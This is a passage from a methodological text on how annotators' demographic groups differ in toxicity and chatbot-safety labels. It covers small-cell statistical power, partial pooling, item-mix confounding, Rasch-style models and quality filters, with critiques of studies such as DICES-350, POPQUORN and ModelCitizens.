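The recruits were supposed to be balanced by age and race, but the panel has 18 older white annotators and only two white Millennials. Any comparison between white annotators and the rest is therefore partly a comparison between older and younger people. Prabhakaran and colleagues considered some combinations of age and race too small to test.

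Everyone in DICES-350 labelled all 350 conversations, so nearly all the uncertainty about averages comes from the number of people. Measured in standard deviations of the annotators' averages, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 0.55 between all women and all men, and 0.8 between Black and white annotators. It is 1.0 between the nine white men and everyone else, and 1.4 between the four multiracial women and everyone else. For the nine white men against the nine Asian women it is at least 1.3, which means that in about four out of five random pairs the person from the stricter group would be the stricter of the two. (These are calculations from the cell counts, using the normal approximation, which is slightly optimistic for groups this small.)

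One person can also change a small group's average a lot. Leaving aside "unsure" answers, white men called about 25% of conversations unsafe, compared with about 33% for the whole panel. If one of the nine white men had called 60% of the conversations unsafe instead of 25%, the group's average would have risen by almost four points, half the gap.

Differences must be even larger to be detectable in a single conversation. For the reply about the lynching tree, the gap between Black and white annotators was 34 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 61 because the two groups had only 23 and 25 people. Comparing two race-by-gender groups of nine people each would require a true gap of about 66 points for 80% power. Groups defined by race alone can therefore support a claim about a conversation that divides people sharply, but groups defined by both race and gender rarely can.

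Small cells can still give significant results. Prabhakaran and colleagues tested how well the members of each cell agree with one another and with everyone else, and five of the ten cells had a significant result on at least one measure. After correction for the number of tests, two results remained significant. White men agreed with one another unusually well relative to their agreement with others, and Latine women agreed unusually well with people outside their group. The permutation test behind these findings controls false positives even in a cell of nine, but it can't prevent exaggerated effects, so the direction of such a result is more trustworthy than its size. The agreement among the nine white men is calculated from only 36 pairs of people, and each man is in eight of them.

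### Partial pooling

An analyst with small cells seems to have two options: estimate each cell separately and accept the noise, or merge cells and lose the differences. Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the true averages of the cells as draws from a common distribution, just as random intercepts do for annotators, and pulls each cell's observed average towards what the model expects of it. If $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true cell averages around that expectation, $s^2$ the variance of annotators' averages within a cell, and $n$ the number of people in the cell, then the cell keeps this fraction of its observed deviation:

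$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}$$

If $s^2$ is 0.32, as in POPQUORN, and the true cell averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the model shrinks a cell average that is 0.60 points above expectation to 0.40 points above for a cell of 16 people, 0.32 for a cell of nine and 0.20 for a cell of four. The smallest cells shrink most because chance produces extreme averages most often in them. Over many cells, this counteracts the exaggeration described above.

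Pooling also makes a small group with a truly unusual view look ordinary. If multiracial women differed by 0.60 points, the pooled estimate from four of them would average 0.20. Only recruiting more multiracial women can solve this. With just ten cells, the data provide little information about $\tau$, so the amount of pooling depends partly on the analyst's assumptions.

Homan and colleagues present Bayesian multilevel models as a way to study such groups. Their data came from three rounds of annotation. In each of the first two, 96 annotators from India and the United States rated subsets of the same 990 conversations, and in the third the DICES-350 panel rated its 350. They counted a conversation as unsafe for an annotator who answered "unsafe" to any safety question about it. They gave race, gender, age, education and round separate effects in one version of the model, and let the effect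 of race depend on each of the others in another.

The next table gives the second model's estimates for race and gender together. Each estimate is the gap between women and men in one racial group minus the same gap among white annotators. A positive value means that women in that group, relative to men, lean more towards "unsafe" than they do among white annotators. The unit is the standard deviation of the noise in a single judgement.

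| Race or ethnicity | Annotators | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 24 | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
| South Asian | 46 | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 |
| Black | 30 | −0.29 | −1.02 to 0.45 |
| Latine | 36 | −0.03 | −0.67 to 0.63 |
| Multiracial | 11 | −0.05 | −1.08 to 0.96 |
| Indigenous | 10 | 0.13 | −1.08 to 1.33 |

Only the East Asian interval excludes zero, and it nearly includes it. The paper prints this estimate as an odds ratio of 0.465 and concludes that East Asian women are 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe. That is a misreading, because the number compares two gender gaps. To compare East Asian women with white men, one has to add the separate terms for being East Asian and for being a woman, which gives −0.66 for the first round. In the third round another term of 0.70 for East Asian annotators applies, and the difference almost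 disappears. (These sums use the published medians, so they come without intervals.)

The printed values are exponentials of coefficients from a probit model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one, so they aren't odds ratios either. The same is true of the factor of 3.08 for South Asian annotators mentioned earlier, and the true odds ratio would be larger.

The models also pool less than their name suggests. Their random intercepts pool information across annotators and conversations, but with about 400 judgements per person, pooling hardly changes an annotator's estimated strictness. The terms for race and gender are ordinary coefficients, constrained only by a wide prior centred on zero. For multiracial annotators in the second round, the estimate is almost exactly zero and the interval runs from −3.3 to 3.4. These figures probably just reflect the prior, because the data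 contain no information about the term.

A wide prior does little to rein in extreme estimates for a cell of only a few people. Homan and colleagues describe Indigenous annotators without a college education as "a staggering 3.12 times more likely" to report unsafe content, with an interval from 0.79 to 15.71. The study had ten Indigenous annotators across all levels of education. The interval includes both the possibility of no effect and implausibly large effects, and a large point estimate from so few people tends to shrink in a larger sample. Homan and colleagues also acknowledge that letting race interact with the other attributes barely improved the predictions.

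To pool the cells themselves, an analyst can write the model in R as `label ~ race + gender + (1 | race:gender) + (1 | annotator) + (1 | item)`. This pulls each cell's estimate towards the value that race and gender predict separately, so a combined effect stands out only if it is large or shared by many people.

### Comparing a language model with each group

Group size also limits research on whose judgement a language model reproduces. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 rate the conversations in DICES-350 and correlated its ratings with the average ratings of 112 annotators. The correlation was 0.59, higher than the 0.51 for the median annotator. They then calculated the correlation separately for each of the ten groups defined by race and gender.

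Comparing these correlations directly would favour the larger groups, because an average over more people contains less noise. The average of three random annotators correlated 0.72 with the full panel's average. Movva and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the demographic labels among annotators 5,000 times, which shows what correlations random groups of the same size would have produced. All ten real correlations fell within the middle 99% of the shuffled ones. For Latine women, that range was 0.44 to 0.64, so GPT-4 could have matched them noticeably better or worse than other people without the test detecting it. Halving the range would take roughly four times as many annotators.

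Movva and colleagues conclude that the dataset is too small to settle the question. They add that annotators within a group varied about as much as the whole panel. The standard deviation of annotators' individual correlations with GPT-4 was 0.107 overall and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups.

Larger collections of data have not given consistent results either. Alipour and colleagues compared two newer models with annotators in five datasets. In POPQUORN, the models agreed more with women in some resamples and more with men in others. Across all five datasets, only one difference between groups kept its direction. The models agreed less with Black than with white annotators, but only when the researchers averaged the labels. Even the interval for this difference is probably too narrow, because they resampled ratings rather than people.

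A newer method did find a difference in DICES-350. *AltRA-Test* (2026) checks whether a language model can stand in for a human annotator. Four models passed when the human panels came from the whole pool. When a model had to pass separately in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, only Gemma-3-12B succeeded, and the other three all failed among Latine annotators. Those three failures are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because all three models were compared with the same small set of Latine annotators. If those people happen to be unusual, every model that differs from them will fail.

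## Checking which items each group rated and which items carry the difference

Recruiting enough people from each group doesn't make their ratings comparable if the groups read different texts. Suppose women and men both call 20% of mild comments and 80% of severe comments toxic, but the women happen to receive mostly mild comments and the men mostly severe ones. The men will then label a larger share of their comments toxic, even though both groups judge comments the same way.

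| | Mild comments | Severe comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from women | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| "Toxic" labels from women | 160 (20%) | 160 (80%) | 320 (32%) |
| Labels from men | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| "Toxic" labels from men | 40 (20%) | 640 (80%) | 680 (68%) |

The men look more than twice as strict, although gender did not affect anyone's labels. Recruiting more annotators the same way would only make the 36-point gap look more certain.

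### Comparing groups within items

The remedy is to compare women and men on the same comment and then average over comments. If $\bar Y_{i1}$ is the average label that one group gave to item $i$ and $\bar Y_{i0}$ the average from the other group, the within-item gap is

$$\hat\beta_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(\bar Y_{i1} - \bar Y_{i0})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where the weight $w_i$ is larger for items with several labels from each group. In the example this gap is zero.

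Items that only one group labelled drop out of the sum, and when one group is small, these can be most of the items. The table shows what to expect when each item has five labels and annotators are assigned at random.

| Group's share of annotators | Items with labels from both groups | Items with two or more labels from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 4% | 18% | 1.5% |
| 13% | 50% | 13% |
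| 50% | 94% | 81% |

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) tests whether annotators' attributes help explain why some items in toxicity and hate-speech datasets polarise people. Some groups are missing from its results because no polarised item had more than one annotator from them, so their absence doesn't show that they agree with everyone else.

Batches make the overlap between the items each group rated more uneven. In CTDP, a batch without a Black annotator adds 20 comments that no Black annotator rated. Maurer and colleagues warn that a dataset's annotators can mirror the population overall while many of its batches and items are rated only by annotators from the majority groups. None of the four datasets they analysed includes batch numbers, so for CTDP they reconstructed the batches from comments that shared the same annotators.

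Without fitting a model, the analyst can check whether the groups rated equally toxic items by calculating, for each annotator, the average label that other people gave to the same items, and then comparing these averages between groups. In the example, with many annotators per comment, the averages would be 32% for the women's comments and 68% for the men's, so the items account for the entire gap. Topic, length and source are also worth comparing, because two sets of comments can be equally severe but about different things.

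### Why item intercepts may not be enough

A mixed model with a random intercept for each item also adjusts for severity, but less completely than one might expect. It assumes that an item's severity is unrelated to who labelled it, and it pulls each item's baseline towards the overall average. With only five labels per comment the pull is strong, and the model credits some of the leftover severity to gender. In the example, a linear mixed model would still report a gap of about 19 points. With 100 labels per comment, the gap would shrink to about one point. (These figures are a large-sample calculation that ignores differences in strictness between annotators.)

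Estimating a separate, unrestricted baseline for every item removes the problem. Unlike separate baselines for annotators, item baselines don't absorb the effect of gender, because an item can have both female and male annotators. Another solution is to keep the random intercepts and add the share of women among each item's annotators as a predictor.

Maurer and colleagues found what they believe is a case of mismatched items in Measuring Hate Speech. Of the 677 effects in their model, 15 had a 90% credible interval that excluded zero. One was an interaction between being Hindu and the number of tokens that a grammatical tagger could not classify, such as slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. This would suggest that such tokens affect Hindu annotators' labels differently from other people's. But they found that the comments with many of these tokens happened to have more Hindu annotators,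 who tended to label them as not hateful. They concluded that the interaction was an artefact of which annotators had rated which comments.

The artefact appeared even though their model included random intercepts for both items and annotators. This may be partly because each comment had few labels. The model's strong shrinkage may also have pushed a general effect of unusual tokens towards zero, so that the effect showed up in the interaction instead. It is also possible that some Hindu annotators understood words that others did not. Ruling that out would take more labels from non-Hindu annotators on the same comments.

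Random assignment keeps groups from rating systematically different items, but only if it covers everyone in the comparison. If a study recruits Indian annotators on Monday and American annotators on Tuesday, and its software hands out comments in a fixed order, the two groups will read different comments even though nobody chose what to read. A safer design collects a fixed number of labels from each group for every item.

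### Selected items

Even when both groups label the same items, the average gap between them applies only to that mix of items. Suppose two groups differ by 20 percentage points on comments that mention one group's identity and not at all on other comments. If two-thirds of the comments in a dataset mention that identity, the average gap is about 13 points. If 3% of the comments on a platform mention it, the average gap there is 0.6 points. Both averages are correct, and they differ only because the researchers chose a larger share of comments that mention the identity.

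Researchers rarely label a random sample of ordinary text, because most of it is harmless and the labels would be expensive and uninteresting. CTDP, POPQUORN and D3CODE all favoured borderline comments. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) instead selected comments by topic in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. They drew 8,500 comments that mentioned African Americans, 8,500 that mentioned LGBTQ people and 8,500 that mentioned neither from about two million comments on news articles. To protect the annotators, they also capped the share of comments that scored above 0.6 on Perspective, an automated toxicity detector, at 30%.

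Three groups of annotators labelled these comments: African American people, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. By design, two-thirds of the comments mentioned an identity. Where the average toxicity labels of the control pool and another pool were at least one point apart, the share was 71%, close to that of the whole dataset. Where the averages were identical, it was about 49%. Goyal and colleagues take this gap as support for asking members of the groups concerned, but it comes mostly from the comments on which the averages matched. Many of these were probably so harmless that all ten annotators chose "not toxic", and harmless comments may mention identities less often.

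Selecting items by their labels does more damage, because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose three women and three men label each comment, and each person has a 50% chance of calling it toxic. An analyst who wants to study "comments that women find toxic" keeps those that at least two of the women flagged. In this subset, women call 75% of comments toxic and men 50%. The selection causes the entire 25-point gap, and keeping comments that at least two of the men flagged would reverse it.

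*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) uses a selection of this kind for a different purpose. It presents a model that predicts how members of the group a comment targets will label it. One of the paper's measures, the "target offense error", counts only comments to which the targeted annotators gave an average label of at least 1, meaning they found them at least somewhat offensive. That makes sense for checking whether a model detects offence, but comparing targeted annotators with everyone else on the same subset would be a mistake, especially as the data come from CTDP, where a targeted group's "average" may be one person's opinion.

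A paper's most striking examples often come from the same kind of selection. Goyal and colleagues looked for themes in the 100 comments with the largest differences between pools. One was a sarcastic remark that a man isn't "brown enough" to count as a terrorist, which all five control annotators and none of the five African American annotators called toxic. The labels were reversed for a comment pointing out that a killer was black and his victims white. These reactions are plausible, but if everyone in both pools had an even chance of calling a comment toxic, such a complete split would still occur in about one in 512 comments. Among 5,000 comments that divided people this evenly, about ten would split this way by chance. An analyst can avoid the problem by using some annotators' labels to choose comments and other annotators' labels to measure the gap.

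### Opposite gaps that cancel

An average gap near zero can mean that two groups agree, or that their differences on individual items cancel out. For example, a dataset might contain both comments in which members of a group jokingly use a slur for themselves and coded insults that outsiders often miss.

| | Reclaimed slurs | Coded insults | Half of each | Three-quarters slurs | Three-quarters insults |
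|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members who say "toxic" | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Others who say "toxic" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap | −20 | +20 | 0 | −10 | +10 |

The group appears more lenient than others, equally strict, or stricter depending on the mix of comments, even though no annotator's opinion of any comment has changed. Two studies that sample different mixes can therefore report opposite effects, each correct for its own data.

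The study by Goyal and colleagues is well suited to this check because all three pools labelled the same 25,500 comments. Each pool gave each comment five labels, for a total of 382,500 sets of judgements. The annotators were English speakers in the United States aged 18 to 35 who had answered at least 75% of the screening questions correctly. They rated each comment's toxicity on a four-point scale and judged whether it was an insult, a threat, an identity attack or profane.

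The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label divided by the other pool's odds. A value below 1 means the control pool applied the label less often.

| Label | Control pool against LGBTQ pool | Control pool against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.957 (0.939 to 0.976) | 0.986 (0.968 to 1.004) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 (0.886 to 0.925) | 0.942 (0.923 to 0.962) |
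| Insult | 0.930 (0.912 to 0.948) | 1.066 (1.046 to 1.086) |
| Profanity | 0.957 (0.932 to 0.982) | 0.954 (0.930 to 0.978) |
| Threat | 0.820 (0.784 to 0.858) | 0.714 (0.684 to 0.745) |

Most of these differences are small. If LGBTQ annotators called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call 19.3% toxic at an odds ratio of 0.957. Yet the two pools' average toxicity labels were at least one point apart on 12.5% of the comments. The African American and control pools were that far apart on 12.4%, although their overall difference was not significant. The differences were spread roughly symmetrically in both directions for every kind of label, so they largely cancelled out.

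Some of this disagreement is noise, because each average comes from only five people. If half of each pool would call a comment toxic and the other half not toxic, the averages would differ by a point or more about 11% of the time by chance. Most comments divide people less evenly, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12%, but 12% still overstates the real disagreement between the groups.

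The direction of the overall difference is also uncertain. Among the strongly disputed comments, the control pool found more toxic than either of the other pools did. Goyal and colleagues report 7.2% for the control pool and 4.5% for the African American pool. These appear to be shares of all comments, because the two pools' shares of disputed comments should add up to nearly 100%. The published scale runs from −2 for "very toxic" to 1 for "not toxic", so when two averages are a point apart, the lower one must be at or below zero, roughly where the paper starts counting a comment as toxic. In the regression, however, the control pool was slightly less likely to label a comment toxic. Both results can be true, because the regression uses every label. But they would also conflict if the regression had modelled the odds of a higher score, which means a less toxic rating on this scale. Someone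 could check this using the public labels.

The confidence intervals in the table are almost certainly too narrow. Goyal and colleagues entered annotator and comment ID numbers as covariates, but the overall test of their model has only three degrees of freedom, so the model can't have estimated a separate baseline for each annotator. They say their annotators numbered in the hundreds, which means each gave at least 380 labels on average. A correlation of 0.03 between labels from the same annotator would be enough to make the LGBTQ toxicity difference statistically insignificant. The estimate in POPQUORN was 0.24, and a correlation that high would make even the largest difference, for threats, borderline.

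Each odds ratio also averages over all topics, although the research questions were about how African American and LGBTQ annotators judge comments related to their own groups. Separate estimates for the three sets of 8,500 comments would answer those questions more directly.

### Targeted groups in ModelCitizens

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a comparison. Its dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Each post has six labels, three from members of the group it is about (the ingroup) and three from other people (the outgroup). The 828 annotators, all living in the United States, rated how toxic a post would be to the group it is about, on a scale from 1 to 5, so an outgroup label is partly a guess about how members of that group would feel.

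The outgroup gave higher toxicity ratings than the ingroup for posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings for posts about Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues call it "amplified harm" when the outgroup sees harm that the ingroup doesn't, and "missed harm" when the outgroup overlooks harm that the ingroup sees. Amplified harm was more common overall, but posts about Asian people had more missed harm, and the two were fairly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Pooling all the groups into one comparison would therefore lead readers to conclude that the outgroup is too strict, which is wrong for posts about Asian people.

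The two groups disagreed on 27.5% of posts, but this is weaker evidence of a group difference than it seems, because each side had only three labels per post. If every annotator in either group had a 25% chance of calling a post toxic, the two majorities would differ on about 26% of posts. The imbalance between amplified and missed harm is better evidence, because chance would produce both equally often if the groups were equally strict.

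Suvarna and colleagues tested the differences with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test on the ratings and reported a p-value below 0.01. They don't mention averaging the ratings by annotator or correcting for repeated labels, so the test seems to have treated every label as independent, even though each person gave about 49. If labels from one person are as strongly correlated as in POPQUORN, and differences between posts account for about 40% of the variation, such a test would give a p-value below 0.01 about a third of the time even if the two groups were identical. The posts are not independent either, because the dataset contains only 2,520 different statements, most of which appear again inside one or two invented conversations.

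A better test would use one average per annotator, adjusted for the severity of the posts. If the 828 people were spread evenly over the eight ingroups and eight outgroups, each would have about 52 people. With POPQUORN's variances, the test could then detect a gap of about 0.3 points for a given target group with 80% power. Suvarna and colleagues report the directions of the gaps without estimates and intervals, so it is hard to tell which gaps would be significant in this test. To show that the gap for posts about Asian people differs from the gap for posts about Black people, the difference between the two gaps must itself be tested. The standard error of that difference is about 1.4 times as large as that of a single gap, so the smallest detectable difference is about 0.44 points.

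If the directions hold up, they help explain why studies disagree about gender. In ModelCitizens, women rated posts about women as less toxic than outsiders did. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did. Maurer and colleagues found signs in D3CODE that women give higher ratings to comments with slurs related to prostitution. These results don't contradict each other, because they concern different texts. The question also differed, since only ModelCitizens asked outsiders to judge harm to someone else.

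A model with a by-item slope can show that a gap varies from comment to comment, but not which kinds of comments are responsible. To find that out, the analyst needs to categorize the comments, for example by the group a comment is about, whether it contains a slur or whether it quotes someone else. The analyst should choose the categories before looking at the labels, because otherwise it is easy to pick the ones that make the gap look largest. The analyst should then estimate the gap separately for each category.

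### Stating which items a result covers

*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) examines how the wording of comments in Measuring Hate Speech relates to the labels of white annotators and annotators of colour. It keeps only comments that target people of colour, which leaves 44,813 labels. This restriction is less precise than it looks, because anyone who isn't white counts as a person of colour whichever group a comment attacks. A Black annotator reading an anti-Asian comment is therefore in the same category as an Asian annotator. The paper interprets its results as differences in which cues go with higher hate-speech ratings, and explicitly not as stable properties of racial groups.

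A useful description of the items covers their source and language, the filters that the researchers applied and whether those filters used the labels themselves, the mix of topics and severity, and how much context the annotators saw. Context can change the gap between groups for the same sentence. When Suvarna and colleagues placed statements inside conversations, disagreement between insiders and outsiders fell for statements about Asian and Black people and rose for statements about the other groups.

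A description of the items behind Goyal and colleagues' toxicity result might read: "English comments on news articles from one discontinued platform, two-thirds of them chosen because they mention African American or LGBTQ people, and at most 30% with a Perspective score above 0.6." A description for ModelCitizens would have to include the fact that all the statements are machine-written. They come from Toxigen, a dataset made for testing detectors on adversarial and implicit hate speech. GPT-4o picked the most informative statements, the researchers then balanced toxic and harmless ones, and GPT-4o also wrote the conversations around them.

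If a study reports the gap for each type of item, readers can calculate the average gap for a different mix of items. That average is $\sum_t \pi_t \delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the gap on items of type $t$ and $\pi_t$ is the share of such items in the text the reader cares about. Someone who runs a news site could reweight Goyal and colleagues' comments this way, which include 8,500 about neither group. This works only if each type in the dataset resembles the same type on the site, and it can't provide a gap for types that the researchers left out. ModelCitizens has no posts written by people, so reweighting it can't show how insiders and outsiders would judge posts that people wrote.

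## Separating strictness and rating errors from a different view of the content

Even when two groups rate the same items, a gap between their averages doesn't show that they see the content differently. Suppose annotators read four conversations with a chatbot and judge whether its last reply is unsafe. In conversations A and B, the user writes something hateful and the chatbot replies mildly. In C and D, the reply itself is objectionable. The table gives made-up figures for the share of each group that answers "unsafe".

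| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Group 2, if its members are stricter about everything | 29% | 52% | 71% | 87% | 60% |
| Group 2, if many of them recognise a coded insult in B's reply | 20% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Group 2, if half of them judge the whole conversation | 40% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Group 2, if one in five always answers "unsafe" | 36% | 52% | 68% | 84% | 60% |

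The averages differ by ten points in every case. The groups disagree about what a particular reply means only when it contains the coded insult. General strictness is also a real difference, but it is a difference in how toxic a reply must seem before people label it toxic. Judging the wrong text and answering without reading are errors, and a researcher would be wrong to report them as a group's perspective.

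### Strictness and differential item functioning

Psychologists developed item response models for exams, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Applied to labels, these models separate an annotator's strictness from an item's severity. The simplest is the Rasch model, which for yes/no labels has the form

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_i + a_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ calls item $i$ unsafe. The terms $b_i$ and $a_j$ mean the same as before, but are now in log-odds. To compare groups, the analyst adds $(\beta + \gamma_i)\,G_j$ to the right-hand side. Here $\beta$ is the group's overall strictness, and $\gamma_i$ is differential item functioning: a group difference on item $i$ that remains after overall strictness is accounted for. The by-item slope $d_i$ did the same job in the mixed model.

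Subtracting group 1's log-odds from group 2's gives:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter about everything | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coded insult in B | 0 | 1.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Half judge the whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| One in five always answers "unsafe" | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

If group 2 is stricter about everything, $\beta$ is 0.50 and every $\gamma_i$ is zero. With the coded insult, $\beta$ is zero and $\gamma_B$ is 1.79, which multiplies the odds by six.

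That second solution depends on an assumption, because the labels would be exactly the same if group 2 were stricter by 1.79 on everything and unusually lenient about A, C and D. A common convention sets the average $\gamma_i$ to zero. This gives a $\beta$ of 0.45, a $\gamma_B$ of 1.34 and a $\gamma_i$ of −0.45 for each of the other three replies, so group 2 appears too lenient about them. To avoid this, the analyst needs either anchor items, on which there is good reason to expect no difference, or the assumption that most items work the same way for both groups.

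We also can't tell the cause of differential item functioning from its presence alone. When half of group 2 judges the whole conversation, A and B stand out much as they would if the group objected to the replies. The careless fifth is easier to find because those people give every item the same label. Estimates for single items are imprecise. With 25 annotators in each group, the difference of 1.79 on B would have a standard error of about 0.65.

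### Comments about Black and white people

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus suits this kind of analysis because its creators built it around an item response model. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model as

$$\log\frac{p_{ijqk}}{p_{ijq(k-1)}} = \theta_i - \delta_q - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

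for the odds that annotator $j$ gives comment $i$ the rating $k$ on question $q$ instead of the rating just below it. The comment's hatefulness is $\theta_i$, the difficulty of the question is $\delta_q$, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for that step of the scale. The term $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's severity, which runs in the opposite direction to strictness as used so far: an annotator with high severity gives fewer hateful ratings. In the original analysis of the corpus, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) put the reliability of the severity estimates at 94%. That is probably too high, since the model treats one person's ten answers about a comment as independent once it has allowed for the other terms.

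Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, asked whether annotators react more strongly to comments about their own group. They fitted the model once to 19,686 annotations of comments targeting Black people and once to 7,333 annotations of comments targeting white people, holding the question difficulties fixed. For each of 4,276 people who had rated both kinds, they subtracted the person's severity in the Black-target fit from their severity in the white-target fit. A positive difference, or "lean", means the person is readier to see hate in comments about Black people.

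The median lean was 0.35 for Black annotators and −0.03 for white annotators, with a p-value of 0.00013. Expressed as odds, a Black annotator was typically 1.42 times as likely to move up a rating when the target was Black instead of white, against 0.97 times for a white annotator. The ratio of the two is about 1.46, enough to turn an even chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings into a 59% chance. (One sentence in the paper describes both groups as more lenient towards comments about themselves, but its estimates and abstract show the opposite.)

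Annotators' leans also differed by political ideology, religion, gender and sexual orientation, but not by income or education. Liberal, non-religious, female and queer annotators leaned further towards seeing hate in comments about Black people than conservative, Christian, male and straight annotators did.

This design removes overall strictness from the lean and gives the test one value per person, but the individual values are very noisy. The two sets of comments contain at most about six annotations per person, and when Sachdeva and colleagues tested each annotator separately, most showed no significant lean. Careless answers, unlike strictness, don't cancel out. Someone who answers at random will seem too lenient about the more hateful set and too strict about the milder one, so a group with more careless members could show a lean for that reason alone.

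The model uses only the difference between a comment's hatefulness and an annotator's severity, so if every annotator reacted more strongly to one set of comments, the model would estimate those comments to be more hateful. White annotators' lean of almost zero therefore shows only that they are close to the average of a panel that includes many of them, not that they are even-handed. The difference between the groups' leans doesn't depend on where zero is set.

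*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) applies the same idea to eight social groups, fitting a separate Rasch model to the items about each group. This gives every annotator eight scores without requiring any label to be treated as correct.

### Judging the wrong text

The example in which half a group judges the whole conversation resembles what happened in DICES-350, where annotators were supposed to judge only the chatbot's last reply. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) approximates each person's labels with a short list of rules. A language model first marked which concepts, such as "model: asks a follow-up question", occurred in each conversation. An algorithm then looked for combinations of concepts that predicted when the person would answer "unsafe". Comparing these rules with rules fitted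 to safety experts' labels showed that some annotators consistently flagged conversations in which the user was harmful but the chatbot responded safely.

They count this as a misunderstanding of the task, but don't say how many annotators did it. Their data also include the 19 people whom the dataset's creators had excluded as unreliable. And the annotators may have been right to judge the conversation, because Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content or unfair bias.

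Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these disagreements to an ambiguous safety policy, but acknowledge that ambiguity is often hard to distinguish from a difference in values. The rules describe what people flag but can't establish why they flag it.

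This uncertainty affects the conversation about the lynching tree, which far more Black than white annotators called unsafe. Some annotators may have judged the user's suggestion and others the chatbot's cheerful reply. If both groups misread the task equally often, the gap is still informative, but it combines answers to two questions. If one group misread it more often, part of the gap is an artefact. Asking about the user's message and the reply separately would remove the ambiguity.

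At a minimum, every group needs the same instructions. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which studies how the collection method affects hate speech labels, cites decades of survey research in which the wording and order of questions changed people's answers.

### Who the quality filter removes

Researchers who suspect carelessness usually drop some annotators, which can change a demographic gap as much as the carelessness would. Aroyo and colleagues picked out the 19 by hand, using signs such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Neither sign involves disagreement with the majority, which is a strength of the method. The exclusion rates below come from subtracting their final panel from the people they recruited, a calculation they don't report.

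| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be removed. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.03, modest evidence given that it is one of several possible comparisons. (Rates by age aren't worth calculating, because Aroyo and colleagues count 49 Gen Z annotators in the final panel and Prabhakaran and colleagues count 34.)

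Whether this matters depends on how the removed annotators answered. Suppose the remaining women and men both call 33% of conversations unsafe, and all 19 removed annotators answered "safe" throughout. Keeping them would lower the women's figure to 30% and the men's to 25%, creating a gap of five percentage points.

Giving every item the same label is good evidence of carelessness when an annotator rates 350 varied conversations, but not when they rate 20 comments, the size of a batch in CTDP. A sincere annotator who finds 5% of comments toxic would flag none of 20 about 36% of the time, while one who finds 20% toxic would do so about 1% of the time. Excluding annotators whose answers are all identical would therefore remove many lenient people and hardly any strict ones, shrinking a real gap between a lenient group and a strict one.

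Filters based on agreement with the majority are more dangerous. If 80% of a panel's annotators belong to one group and 20% to another, everyone reads carefully, and the groups hold opposite views on half the items, then members of the smaller group will agree with the majority on about half of the items. A rule that drops anyone below 60% agreement removes all of them and makes the remaining data look cleaner.

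*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political opinions on Reddit, uses a rule of this type, treating workers as malicious if less than 25% of their labels match the majority of the other seven people who labelled the same post. The threshold is loose, because careful annotators with minority views would have to disagree with the majority on more than three-quarters of posts to fall below it. But someone choosing at random among "pro", "anti" and "neither" would match a third of the time, so the rule is better at catching people who persistently choose unpopular labels than people who guess.

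*Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) discards annotators who answer "yes" unusually often. If the question were "is this toxic?", the same rule would remove strict annotators.

Test questions have a related weakness. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) distinguishes attention checks, such as asking for the third word on the page, from gold questions, which have a known answer to the real task. Attention checks don't penalise opinions, but people can pass them and still do the task badly. Gold questions test the task itself, but they treat somebody's judgement as correct. That would matter a great deal in DICES-350, where the experts and the crowd's majority disagreed on 34% of conversations. In most of these, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe".

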